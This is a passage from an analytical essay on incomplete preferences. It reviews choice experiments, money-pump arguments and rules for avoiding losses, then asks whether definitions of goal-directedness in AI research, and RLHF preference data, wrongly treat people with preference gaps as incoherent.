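Researchers can also offer the same pair of options again as part of different menus. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues offered people menus of two to five headsets. The headsets cost about the same but differed in ways that made them hard to compare. For example, the only wireless one came from a little-known brand. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could defer at a small cost.

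Of the people forced to choose, 57% were fully consistent, compared with 71% of those who could defer. The forced group became more consistent as the experiment went on, but the group that could defer showed no clear change. These results fit the idea that some inconsistency comes from forcing people to choose between options they cannot rank. They also suggest that part of what looks like learning in forced-choice experiments is people getting used to being forced to choose.

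Costa-Gomes and colleagues then compared utility maximisation with a model of incomplete preferences, in which a person chooses an option only if she likes it at least as much as everything else on the menu, and otherwise defers. One participant's choices fitted this model perfectly. Call four of the headsets V, W, Y and Z. The participant chose V from a menu of V, W and Y, and chose Z from a menu of W, Y and Z. She deferred when offered only V and Z, and deferred again when offered all four, so the gap between V and Z returned in the larger menu.

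The model fitted 29% of the people who could defer better than utility maximisation did, and 81% of those who deferred at least once. These figures are weaker evidence for the model than they look, because utility maximisation has to treat every deferral as a mistake and so will nearly always fit a frequent deferrer worse. The model fitted only 30% of the deferrers perfectly. Deferral is also an unreliable sign of a gap. In the first version of the experiment, 58 other people, whom Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded from the analysis, deferred when the menu contained just one headset and there was nothing to compare.

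Gerasimou's experiment, in which people could select several options, depends less on deferral. The 273 participants saw 50 menus made from six pairs of gift cards. Allowing multiple selections helps distinguish indifference from indecision. Suppose the woman may select several careers, and selects each one unless she prefers another on the menu to it. Offered law and music, she selects both. When law+, the legal career with the raise, is added to the menu, she selects law+ and music but drops law. If she had been indifferent between law and music, she would have dropped both, because she would have preferred law+ to each of them. Such menus therefore provide a small-improvement test without requiring her to say that she has no preference.

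Incomplete preferences best explained the choices of 22% of participants. Nearly two thirds of this group were indifferent between some pairs of options and undecided between others. This is better evidence than a count of deferrals, although the analysis allowed each person's choices to depart from the model by up to 10%.

| Experiment | Options | How often the same options returned | Share best described by incomplete preferences |
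|---|---|---|---|
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Five headsets | Each pair appeared in 8 menus | 29% of those who could defer |
| Gerasimou | Six pairs of gift cards | Each pair appeared in 11 menus | 22% of all participants |
| Dohmen and Gerasimou | Seven gambles | Each menu appeared 5 times | No estimate, but 7% always deferred on some menu |

Economists call such preferences "stable" when one set of preferences explains all of a person's choices in the experiment. Neither the headset experiment nor the gift-card experiment repeated a menu on another day, so a gap that lasted an hour would have been enough to produce these results.

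### Information and reflection

The headset experiment also bears on whether people defer because they want to know more. In the first version, participants could try out the headsets before making their final choice, while in the second they learned nothing new. If people had deferred mainly to get more information, they should have deferred more often in the first version. They deferred on an average of 3.8 menus in the first version and 4.8 in the second, which was not a significant difference. However, deferring cost £1 in the first version and only 50 pence in the second, and the lower price may have hidden some interest in the information.

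The comparison also doesn't show whether the gaps remained after participants got more information. Everyone had to choose a headset at the end, so a person who had tried two and still couldn't rank them had no way to show it. A proper test would let participants defer again after trying the headsets.

Repeated deferral is also poor evidence that people reflected each time. In the first round of Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, people took about as long to defer as to choose, roughly 21 seconds. By the last round, they deferred in 5.6 seconds on average and chose in 8.2. Dohmen and Gerasimou infer that people quickly learned which menus they found hard and then spent little time on them. This may be a sensible response to a lasting gap, but someone who gave up too early the first time would behave the same way.

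In other experiments that Dohmen and Gerasimou review, researchers asked people whether they wanted to revise their earlier choices between gambles. The revised choices conformed better to principles of rational choice. To test for gaps, such an experiment would also have to let people revise a choice to "no preference".

### Retesting choices between different kinds of good

None of these three experiments shows whether the woman's gap between law and music would still exist a year later. To test that, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same careers several times, months apart. Each time, the researchers could vary the legal salary to find the range in which a person prefers neither career.

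Suppose that in March the woman prefers neither career when law's income score is between 5.7 and 13.3. Her answers in September could then mean several things:

- If she prefers neither between 6 and 12, the gap is slightly narrower but has lasted.
- If she now switches sharply from music to law at 9, the gap has closed.
- If she switches sharply at 7 in September and at 12 the following March, she has complete preferences on each occasion, but they are unstable.

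An experiment could not distinguish these cases if it recorded only whether she chose law or music at the original salary. It should also let her say whether she feels torn or indifferent, as *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* recommends.

An experiment by Danan and Ziegelmeyer, which Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe, shows how a delay could work. Participants could commit to a gamble or a sum of money, or pay a little to keep both options open and choose a week later. Letting them keep both options open a second time would turn this into a retest. With careers, though, months would pass between the tests, and a person whose gap closed might have changed her values instead of discovering what she had preferred all along. In that case, the gap could still have been stable for years.

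### Whether a commitment closes a gap

The last test concerns the person's own choice, which is hard to measure when changing one's mind carries a fee. Costa-Gomes and colleagues charged people £4 or £6 if their final choice differed from their earlier one, so someone with no preference would have kept the earlier choice to avoid the fee. Dohmen and Gerasimou charged no fee when they asked about switched choices, and people usually preferred the gamble they had chosen last. They may have learned what they preferred, or grown attached to their most recent choice.

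Even if choosing closes a gap, it may close only the one between the options the person chose from. Suppose the woman commits to music. She may only have adopted a plan, which leaves her preferences unchanged. If Chang is right that commitments create reasons, the commitment might instead make a musical career more valuable to her, which we can represent as 6 extra points for fulfilment. Or it might settle how much she cares about income in general, say at a weight of 0.4.

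| What the commitment changes | Law or music | Law+ or music | Two other careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her plans | Gap | Gap | Any gap remains |
| Music's fulfilment score, from 8 to 14 | Prefers music | Gap | Any gap remains |
| Her weight for income, to exactly 0.4 | Prefers music | Prefers music | She can rank them |

In the second row, the extra points bring music's total to 7.0 on the weighting that favours income and 11.0 on the one that favours fulfilment. Law totals 6.8 and 5.2, so she now prefers music. But a small raise opens the gap again, because law+ totals 7.15 on the first weighting, more than music's 7.0. Although the commitment has closed the original gap, she now has no preference when law's income score is between about 8.3 and 27.3, a higher and wider range than before.

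A tester who offered her only the original law job would conclude that her preferences were now complete. Offering law+ as well would distinguish the second row from the third, and asking about two careers she had never considered would show whether the commitment had changed her values more generally. Only a more general change would threaten premise 2. Even a person who had settled exactly how much income matters in a career might still have no preference between a better job abroad and a life near her parents.

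## Checking that people with gaps still pursue goals competently

A defender of definition D could accept that people have lasting preference gaps but treat those gaps as defects. If gaps often prevented people from choosing well, or led them to give up things they valued without getting anything in return, it would be reasonable to say that people are goal-directed only where their preferences are complete.

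### Maximising without optimising

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, observed that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished weighing their options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with distinguishing two standards for such choices. A person optimises if she chooses something at least as good as every alternative. She maximises if she chooses something to which she prefers no alternative. The career example shows the difference:

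| Option | Total at 0.7/0.3 | Total at 0.3/0.7 | Does she like it at least as much as each alternative? | Does she prefer an alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 6.8 | 5.2 | No | Yes, law+ |
| Law+ | 7.15 | 5.35 | No, because of music | No |
| Music | 5.2 | 6.8 | No, because of law and law+ | No |

She can't optimise, because no career on the list is at least as good as all the others on both weightings. But she can maximise by taking either law+ or music. For someone with complete preferences, the two standards coincide, because preferring no alternative to law+ means liking law+ at least as much as each alternative.

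A person with gaps can always maximise if her options are finite in number and her preferences aren't circular. Someone with circular preferences may be unable to. Levy argues in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that this is what is wrong with circular preferences. Whatever such a person chooses, she would rather have something else, and a trader who exploits her is only taking advantage of that defect. The woman with a gap doesn't have this defect, because once she has taken law+ or music, she prefers nothing else that was on offer.

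Her choices may still look inconsistent, because adding law+ to a menu of law and music rules out law but not music. This pattern fails a standard economic test of consistency, the weak axiom of revealed preference, which implies that if law and music are both acceptable in one menu, any other menu containing both must make both acceptable or neither. As *Ever since Ellsberg* notes, Eliaz and Ok proposed a weaker axiom in 2006 that choices based on incomplete preferences can satisfy. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly argues that collecting data by requiring people to state a preference between options they can't compare can make a fully rational person appear only partly rational.

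Some philosophers think that maximising is not enough to justify a choice. On the view Chang calls comparativism, a choice is rational because of how the options compare, so there seems to be no justification for choosing either of two incomparable careers. Hsieh (2007) argues in *Is Incomparability a Problem for Anyone?* that comparativists can accept such choices as justified. This seems plausible, since the fact that no available option is better than the chosen one is also a fact about how the options compare.

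Boot thinks this makes the problem look easier than it is. A government may have to choose between a policy that is better for economic growth and one that is better for the environment. If growth and the environment have no determinate weights, it can't give a complete and impartial justification of its choice. That is a serious difficulty for public decisions, but an agent that can't justify a choice impartially may still be able to pursue a goal. A woman choosing her own career doesn't have to prove that everyone should weigh income as she does.

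### Two swaps that end in a loss

The charge of incompetence is stronger when a person makes several choices in a row. Suppose the woman has an offer of law+. Someone lets her swap it for music, and then swap music for law. If she accepts both swaps, she ends with law when she could have kept law+, which is better on both weightings. This is a money pump. Philosophers use similar ones to defend transitivity, and Chang described one for incomparable options in 1997.

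Her preferences allow both swaps, because she has a gap between law+ and music and another between music and law. But they don't require either swap, and she can avoid the loss by refusing just one. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore calls this kind of pump "non-forcing". Someone with circular preferences can face a forcing pump, where refusing at any step would be irrational. A non-forcing pump may also fail to benefit the trader, because if the woman accepts music and then keeps it, the trader has only exchanged music for law+.

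The loss can be much larger than a small raise. Suppose she starts with a legal career that scores 13 for income, swaps it for music, and then swaps music for a legal career that scores 6. Her totals fall from 10.3 to 5.4 and from 6.7 to 4.6. If she decided each swap by tossing a coin, she would have a one in four chance of losing this much. A competent person should have a better way than luck to avoid the loss.

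### Changing one's mind and sticking with a career

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Broome thinks such a series of choices is puzzling only if the person does not repudiate her earlier choice. But the money pump is a problem for someone who hasn't changed her mind. Broome's reply explains why some losses are unproblematic, but it doesn't give the woman a way to avoid the others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia reports three replies from Hsieh, all concerning the point of having a career. Constantly switching between law and music is much like choosing neither, which is worse than choosing either. A career also needs continued engagement to succeed, so someone who keeps switching has misunderstood what makes it worth choosing. And someone who has chosen music may need to take a favourable view of whatever supports that career in order to succeed, in which case the attractions of law may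 no longer apply to her in the same way.

These are good reasons for an established musician to refuse the swap back to law. They help less if she gets both offers on the same afternoon, before she has started either career. They also depend on the kind of option. Gustafsson introduces gaps with an apple and an orange, and the value of eating either doesn't depend on staying committed to it.

### Refusing anything worse than an option already turned down

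Thornley (2023) gives a more general reply in *There are no coherence theorems*. He was writing about artificial agents, but the reply applies equally to people. His rule is never to choose an option if you have already turned down something you prefer to it. The woman turned down law+ for music, so she must refuse to swap music for law, because she prefers law+ to law. She keeps music, which by her own preferences is no worse than law+. The rule doesn't require her to act against a preference, because she doesn't prefer law to music.

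Thornley shows that this holds more generally if the person's strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance what offers she will get, and she can predict her own later choices. In a simple case, the argument runs:

1. Suppose that she can keep X or move on to a choice between Y and Z. She moves on only if she does not prefer X to both of them.
2. Suppose that she does move on, and that the rule then excludes Y because she prefers X to Y.
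3. The rule would make her act against a preference only if she preferred Y to Z.
4. But by transitivity she would then prefer X to Z as well. She would prefer X to both options, and would not have moved on.

If she can't foresee her later options, the rule may forbid all of them. Suppose she swaps law+ for music and the orchestra unexpectedly closes, leaving her only law and an even worse legal job. Read literally, the rule forbids both, because they are worse than law+, which she turned down.

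Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) avoids this by using past options only to break ties. Under his rule, the woman compares whole plans and discards any plan if she prefers another. If several remain, she also discards those that are worse than a plan she could have followed earlier. After the orchestra closes, she can take law because she prefers it to the only alternative.

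Petersen also considers gains that a person misses. Suppose the woman has law and can swap it for music, and then swap music for law+. If she accepts only swaps she positively prefers, she never takes music, and ends with law when she could have had law+. Under Petersen's rule, she compares the plans in advance and rejects staying in law. He proves that someone who follows the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that she could foresee. With some further conditions, the result also covers uncertain offers. If nobody told her about law+, she might still miss it, but someone with complete preferences who lacked the same information could miss it too.

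### The cost of letting history count

Under these rules, what a person may choose depends on her past. Suppose two musicians have the same preferences and are both offered law. One turned down law+ last week, and the other was never offered it. Only the second musician may accept law, although both now face the same choice.

Gustafsson considers this a mistake. The woman can no longer have law+, so it is a sunk cost, and only her preferences between the options she still has should guide her. Gustafsson argues that the error comes earlier, when she gives up law+:

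1. It is irrational for her knowingly to end up with law when she could have kept law+.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and her beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational.
3. Swapping music for law is not irrational, since law+ is no longer available and she doesn't prefer music to law.
4. So swapping law+ for music was irrational.

He adds that what she actually does later can't affect whether an earlier choice was rational. So if she knows that an offer of law will follow, she should keep law+ even if she would have stayed with music. Rabinowicz rejects step 2, holding that a series of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is. Gustafsson replies that if only the whole series is irrational, that irrationality could not guide her away from the loss at any particular moment.

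On this argument, she can also avoid the loss by keeping law+, without completing her preferences. But oddly, she is then not permitted to take music, which she could otherwise have taken, just because someone will later make her an offer she is free to refuse. Gustafsson uses this requirement of caution to argue that rational preferences must be complete. To show this, he needs only one possible situation, however unlikely, in which gaps would force a person to be irrational. That is a standard for ideally rational agents. A person can pursue her goals competently even if someone could devise a situation that would defeat her.

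Letting history count also seems less objectionable when it only breaks ties. The woman's preferences don't determine whether she should take law or music, so she has to choose some other way. Letting her memory of law+ decide is at least as sensible as tossing a coin. She only has to decline law, not believe that accepting it would be irrational.

The rule requires her to remember what she turned down, though, and her past choices can limit her severely. If she once turned down a legal career that scored 13 for income, the rule forbids her to leave music for one that scores 12, even though she has no preference between music and either legal career. It would be silly to apply the rule after fifteen happy years as a musician. Fifteen years of music followed by law is a different life from one spent entirely in law, so she can't simply compare the two salaries.

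### Herlitz on choosing in two steps

Chang's proposal that commitments create reasons could also stop the swapping, since a woman who has committed to music has a reason to keep it. This is a "two-step" model, in which a person first rules out the inferior options and then uses something else to choose among the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Anders Herlitz objects that such models violate Basic Contraction Consistency. Roughly, this principle requires that an option acceptable in a large menu stay acceptable when other options are removed.

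Suppose the woman first rules out any career to which she prefers another, and then picks the remaining career with the shortest commute. Law has the shortest commute, followed by music and then law+. Commuting matters so little to her that she still prefers law+ to law.

| Careers on offer | Careers left after the first step | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Law, law+ and music | Law+ and music | Music |
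| Law+ and music | Law+ and music | Music |
| Law and music | Law and music | Law |

She chooses music when all three careers are available but not when law+ is removed, which violates the principle. She also falls into the money pump, because she will swap law+ for music and then music for law. Her way of breaking ties leads to this loss every time, so a definite way of breaking ties can be worse than none.

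Herlitz allows that further conditions on the second step might solve the problem. For example, the woman could always break ties with the same weighting, 0.5 each, which never conflicts with her preferences. This weighting ranks law+ above music and law equal to music, so she would refuse to give up law+. Petersen's rule instead solves the problem by making her choice depend on the past. Someone who makes a commitment needs a similar safeguard, such as a rule against abandoning it for a career worse than one she gave up to make it.

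### Whether people gain by completing their preferences

If she could always break ties with a single weighting, perhaps she should adopt it. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that anyone with gaps like hers has an incentive to do something like this. Their example is two people who share a pizza and can each veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one likes anchovy least and the other likes it most. If they start with mushroom, the first vetoes anchovy, and if they start with anchovy, the second vetoes pepperoni. Both would be better off giving up some of their vetoes, so that they could swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni.

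The argument also works for careers if each of the woman's weightings takes the place of a person. Suppose she is equally likely to start in law or music. She can then swap law for music, and after that she can swap music for law+.

| Her rule | Ends in law | Ends in music | Ends in law+ | Average total at 0.7/0.3 | Average total at 0.3/0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only swaps she prefers | 50% | 50% | 0% | 6 | 6 |
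| Always swap law for music, and swap music for law+ half the time | 0% | 50% | 50% | 6.175 | 6.075 |

The second rule leaves her chance of music at 50%, so it only replaces law with law+. She does better on both weightings by sometimes acting as if she had preferences she lacks.

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the problem is the rule of refusing every swap one doesn't positively prefer. A lawyer who can see that music leads to law+ can plan to make both swaps without forming any new preference. Wentworth answered that people usually don't know what offers they will get. Thornley responded that they can still treat the later offer as a gamble. Suppose the lawyer has a 50% chance of being offered law+ after taking music, and would accept it. Taking music then has average totals of 6.175 and 6.075, compared with 6.8 and 5.2 for law. She has no preference between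 these, so she makes no mistake by staying in law.

Thornley also pointed out that a short-sighted person with complete preferences can gain from similar commitments. If many vegetarians want to trade sausage pizza for mushroom, such a person may gain by accepting a mushroom pizza they don't much like. The argument therefore seems to be as much about the benefits of commitment for people who can't plan ahead as about gaps. Other commenters noted that the argument depends on repeated chances to trade, and that agreements can be costly. People often can't reverse a career choice, and few get enough offers for the averages in the table to matter much.

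Even so, a person who plans well may end up acting as if she had fewer gaps. She has a gap between music and any legal career that scores between about 5.7 and 13.3 for income. But after she turns down a legal career that scores 13, the rule about past options lets her swap music only for legal careers that score at least 13. Commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that once such an agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen's article compares such an agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we shouldn't conclude that it preferred hay all along.

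Petersen also proves that the rule always leaves some choices open. His strongest result does not cover the woman's case, because it assumes that if two options are each comparable with a third, they are comparable with each other. Law and music are both comparable with a legal career that scores 14, but not with each other. A more limited result does cover her, and shows that she remains free to choose between law+ and music as long as she has never had an offer that she prefers to either. When past offers do limit her, she is following a plan. She may refuse a legal job because she once turned down a better one, without preferring music to the job she refuses.

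### Gambles on options one cannot rank

Careful planning still leaves a harder problem. Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two envelopes holds a contract for law and which holds one for music. Someone then adds a small raise to the contract in the left envelope. The woman knows about the raise but not which contract is where. If she takes the left envelope, she will get either better-paid law when she could have had music, or better-paid music when she could have had law. Either way, she won't prefer what she gets to what she gave up. Yet the left envelope gives her the same chances of law and music as the right one, with a raise in both cases.

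Francis and Gustafsson discuss cases of this kind in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. On one plausible principle, she must prefer the left envelope, because it offers the same chances of better outcomes. On another, she need not, because she is certain not to like what she gets from the right envelope less than what was in the left. Francis and Gustafsson argue for preferring the left, and the unanimity model gives the same result. If the raise is worth half a point of income, the left envelope averages 6.35 and 6.15 on the two weightings, and the right averages 6 on both. So the woman has a principled way to choose, although philosophers disagree about whether she has to follow it.

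### What competence requires

Completeness does have an advantage. A person with complete and transitive preferences who accepts only swaps for things she likes at least as much can never end up with something worse than she started with, even if she forgets every past offer and never looks ahead. A person with gaps needs some memory or foresight to get the same protection. Most adults remember and plan well enough not to give up a job and then accept a worse version of it the next day.

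However, avoiding losses is not enough for competence. Someone with no preferences would never end up with anything she liked less than what she had given up, but she would not be pursuing any goals. A competent person needs enough preferences to guide her, and has to act on them. People seem to have plenty of preferences. In Nielsen and Rigotti's main sample, even the people who reported gaps could rank most pairs of gambles. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, most of those who still put off decisions at the end were otherwise consistent.

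Gaps can still contribute to failures. A woman who spends ten years unable to decide between law and music, and takes up neither, has managed her life badly. But she prefers either career to having none, so her mistake was failing to act on that preference. She could have avoided it by picking one career and staying with it long enough to make something of it, without ever ranking the two.

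## Applying the result to definitions of goal-directedness

People with preference gaps can make plans, keep to them and avoid pointless losses. Any definition that denies they pursue goals therefore faces a serious objection, but premise 3 is true of fewer definitions than one might expect. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) lists seven earlier accounts of agency and adds its own, and most of the eight do not mention a ranking of options. The paper also comes close to stating premise 1, with the remark that "humans might be the most prototypical example of an agent".

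Definitions fall into four groups according to what they demand:

| What the definition demands | Does a person with a gap qualify? |
|---|---|
| Complete preferences, as in expected utility theory | No |
| Behaviour that some utility function predicts well | Yes, to a high degree, if her gaps are few |
| Adapting when her actions would have different effects | Yes |
| Keeping to a goal, planning for it or achieving it | Yes, if she sticks with what she picks |

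### Maximising expected utility

Decision theorists, economists and many AI researchers describe an agent as something that chooses the policy that best serves an objective. If the objective is a utility function, it assigns every option a number, so the agent can rank any two. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) find this view throughout research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act according to human values. One thesis they attribute to the field is that rational agency "can be characterized as the maximization of expected utility".

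The woman with a gap between law and music is not an agent of this kind. But the thesis is about *rational* agency, so the argument against definition D applies only to writers who also hold that nothing but such an agent has goals.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that alignment researchers tend to formalise goals and intentions as reward functions, which give each state and action a single number. If having a goal means having such a function, a person without one has no goals. Few writers say this outright, but their choice of notation can commit them to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a goal can instead be formalised as a logical condition that the agent tries to make true, and an intention as a partial plan. Neither requires the agent to rank everything else.

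A defender of D might correctly reply that some utility function always fits what a person does, but this is only because the requirement is then empty. A function that assigns one to exactly the things the person did, and zero to everything else, fits any behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that even an "agent" that does nothing can count as maximising utility. To exclude anything, the definition has to restrict what the utility function can be about, and if it has to be about careers, the woman does not meet the definition.

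### Behaviour that a utility function predicts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we can treat something as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict its behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the idea into a calculation. They describe devices by their responses to inputs, and agents "in terms of the function they optimise". An observer starts with equal odds on the two descriptions and updates them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in.

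Their test case was a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was more probable than the device description. The agent description was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the model allows for mistakes. In another run, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. Here the agent description was more probable only when the model allowed for occasional changes of goal. After 100 random steps, the model gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device.

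A woman who studies music for two years and then moves to law resembles the triangle that changed balloons. The model would classify her as an agent whose goal changed once. If she never preferred one career to the other, that description of her goals is wrong, but she is still correctly classified as an agent. If she swapped careers every week, each swap would count as evidence against her being an agent, because the model assumes that goals rarely change.

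MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the choice between two descriptions with a score. In their definition, a decision is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that it is "well-predicted by the hypothesis" that it optimises that function. For a single decision between $n$ options, the score comes to

$$\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\beta(\text{choice}) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right],$$

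where $p_\beta$ is the prediction for someone who tends to choose options with higher utility, and $\beta$ sets how reliably she does so. The second term subtracts what a random guess would achieve. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores zero.

The result depends on which goal the observer has in mind. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just not to be hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness scores measure how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. For example, the woman's choice between law+ and music provides no evidence if the proposed goal is "a good career", because both would achieve it, but if the proposed goal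 is "music", she looks half-hearted.

An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how an observer can also attribute too narrow a goal. They made a task in a small grid easier by enlarging the target area from one square to four. The best policy's score for the true goal fell, but its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the policy always led to the nearest target squares, as if only those squares were the goal. Similarly, if a woman would have accepted either career and chose music because the conservatoire was closer, an observer might think she had always wanted music.

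### Adapting to different effects

Kenton and colleagues define agents as things that "would adapt their policy" if their actions affected the world differently. A firm would charge a different price if it learned that its customers cared more about price. A rock blocking a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A thermostat would not adapt if someone converted its heater into a cooler, so it is not an agent by itself, but the thermostat and its designers together are one.

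The woman passes this test. If law's income score fell from 8 to 5, she would take music, and if it rose to 14, she would take law. Changes that keep the score between about 5.7 and 13.3 need not affect her choice, but the definition does not require her to respond to every change. A tester who made too small a change, such as raising the score to 8.5, might wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about income.

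Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, their procedure correctly identifies the decisions in a system and what each one aims at. One assumption is that "every agent optimises expected utility" in every situation, which requires complete preferences. Another is that an agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one. The woman violates the first assumption and, if she picks arbitrarily, she may also switch without a reason. Suppose she picks law on Monday and, after the law firm repaints its offices, picks music on Tuesday. The tester could wrongly infer that she cares about the paint. The theorem therefore doesn't cover her, even though the definition does. Under weaker conditions, the procedure can still find her decision, but it may also produce some false positives.

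*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its notion of "functional agency" on the same condition and notes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than those applied to humans. Definitions this loose are unlikely to exclude people for having a few gaps in their preferences.

### Keeping to a goal and achieving it

Other definitions depend on whether a system heads for a goal, keeps to it or reaches it. Alex Flint's account, which Kenton and colleagues list, describes something that "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations". The set can have more than one member, so the woman can head for law+ or music without ranking them. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) define agency as the "capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal", which they think we can measure only relative to a frame of reference. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications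 for Superintelligence* is about systems that "robustly encode preferred states and pursue them across contexts". None of these phrases implies that the system can compare every state with every other. Richard Ngo's account, also on Kenton and colleagues' list, is harder to judge because one of its six traits is "coherence". The woman is coherent if that means not working against her own plans, but not if it means having complete preferences.

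Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give an exact definition based on competence. Someone gives the agent a goal $\psi$, and the agent has to achieve it nearly as often as the best possible policy $\pi$ would:

$$P(\psi \mid \text{agent}) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\psi \mid \pi).$$

This has to hold for every goal up to some level of complexity. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.25, the agent has to succeed at least 60% of the time. Richens and colleagues stress that they do not "impose any rationality assumptions" like those of von Neumann and Morgenstern or Savage, which current AI systems do not satisfy.

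A goal in this framework can include alternatives. A maintenance robot might have the goal of either repairing a machine or alerting an engineer, and it does well if it chooses whichever is more likely to work. The woman can treat "join an orchestra or a law firm" the same way, without preferring either. But the definition avoids the question of preference only because someone else supplies the goal. It doesn't explain what makes a goal the agent's own, and Richens and colleagues say they are not offering a complete definition of goal-directed behaviour. Taken literally, the definition also requires more skill than any human has, since nobody performs close to optimally on every moderately complex goal.

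Gaps in preferences matter more to tests of stability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari of whether a system "forms and maintains a stable goal that structures its behavior". At the lowest level, the system only reacts. At the next, it can restate its goals but is easy to redirect, and above that it maintains them within a single context. The woman would seem easy to redirect if she accepted every offer to swap law for music and back again, but not if she treated her first choice as a plan.

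*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) checks whether an agent behaves the same way after researchers rearrange its surroundings without making its task harder. An agent whose preferences don't rank two targets against each other might reach one before the change and the other afterwards. That would look like a bias, even though both targets were acceptable to the agent.

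### How a gap can look like a cycle

Any test that records only choices can misclassify the woman. Suppose that a tester offers her careers in pairs and makes her choose. She takes music over law+, law over music, and law+ over law. If every choice reveals a preference, her preferences form a cycle:

$$\text{music} \succ \text{law+} \succ \text{law} \succ \text{music}.$$

In fact, only her choice of law+ over law expressed a preference. She had a gap in each of the other comparisons and could just as easily have chosen the other option. The tester has recorded a gap as incoherence. Incoherence is much stronger evidence against goal-directedness than a gap is, because someone with circular preferences always prefers another option to the one she has.

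If she tosses a coin whenever she has a gap, there are four equally likely results:

| Law+ or music? | Law or music? | What the tester infers |
|---|---|---|
| Law+ | Law | She ranks law+ first, then law, then music |
| Law+ | Music | She ranks law+ first, then music, then law |
| Music | Music | She ranks music first, then law+, then law |
| Music | Law | Her preferences form a cycle |

The tester is wrong every time but notices a problem in only a quarter of cases. In the other three quarters, the tester credits her with a complete ranking she does not have. If she faced ten unrelated sets of options like this one, the chance of at least one cycle would be $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 94%.

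This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model to produce the kind of answer people choose when comparing pairs. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that "human preferences exhibit cycles", and explains that different attributes can dominate different comparisons. That may be true of some people. Someone might go by income when two salaries are far apart and by fulfilment when they are close. But three forced choices cannot distinguish such a person from someone whose preferences have gaps. Repeating the questions would help, because a person with circular preferences should make the same choices again, whereas someone who fills gaps by tossing a coin often won't. Letting people answer that they have no preference would help more.

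Pooling many people's answers hides even more. Suppose half of a group give income a weight of 0.6, like Maya, and half give it 0.4, like Tom. Everyone chooses law+ over law, and the group splits evenly on the other two comparisons. A group of people who all have the woman's gap and toss coins would produce the same percentages, although everyone in the first group has complete preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a related proof that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the types of people in a mixed group, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers.

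### Why graded definitions are less exposed

A definition of goal-directedness that requires complete preferences excludes a person if there is just one pair of options they cannot rank. A graded definition gives that pair weight only in proportion to how often it comes up.

As an illustration, suppose that a person makes 100 choices between two options. She has a gap in three of them, which she settles by tossing a coin, and otherwise takes what she prefers. A utility function that matches her preferences predicts the other 97 choices and, on average, half of the coin tosses:

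$$0.97 + 0.03 \times 0.5 = 0.985.$$

The function predicts 98.5% of her choices, and no theory could do better, because nobody can predict a coin toss. The 3% comes from the gambles in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, so it is not an estimate for everyday life. MacDermott and colleagues' score is based on the probability the function gives to each choice, but she would still get about 96% or 97% of the maximum, depending on which options her gaps involve.

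The same score is much lower if the tester asks only about careers she finds hard to rank. Suppose people choose many times between law and music, between law+ and music, and between law+ and law, facing each pair equally often. The tester uses whichever utility function over careers best predicts their choices.

| How the person chooses | Score (maximum 0.69) |
|---|---|
| Has complete preferences and follows them | 0.69 |
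| Always takes law+ over law, and otherwise tosses a coin | 0.12 |
| Always takes music over law+, law over music, and law+ over law | 0 |
| Tosses a coin every time | 0 |

For the woman who tosses a coin only when she has a gap in her preferences, the best utility function predicts that she will choose law+ over law 82% of the time, law+ over music 68% of the time, and music over law 68% of the time. The true figures are 100%, 50% and 50%. No utility function can reproduce them, because any function that ranks law+ above law and ranks law and music equally must also rank law+ above music. A model that allowed for gaps would score 0.23, so the utility function captures only about half of the pattern in her choices.

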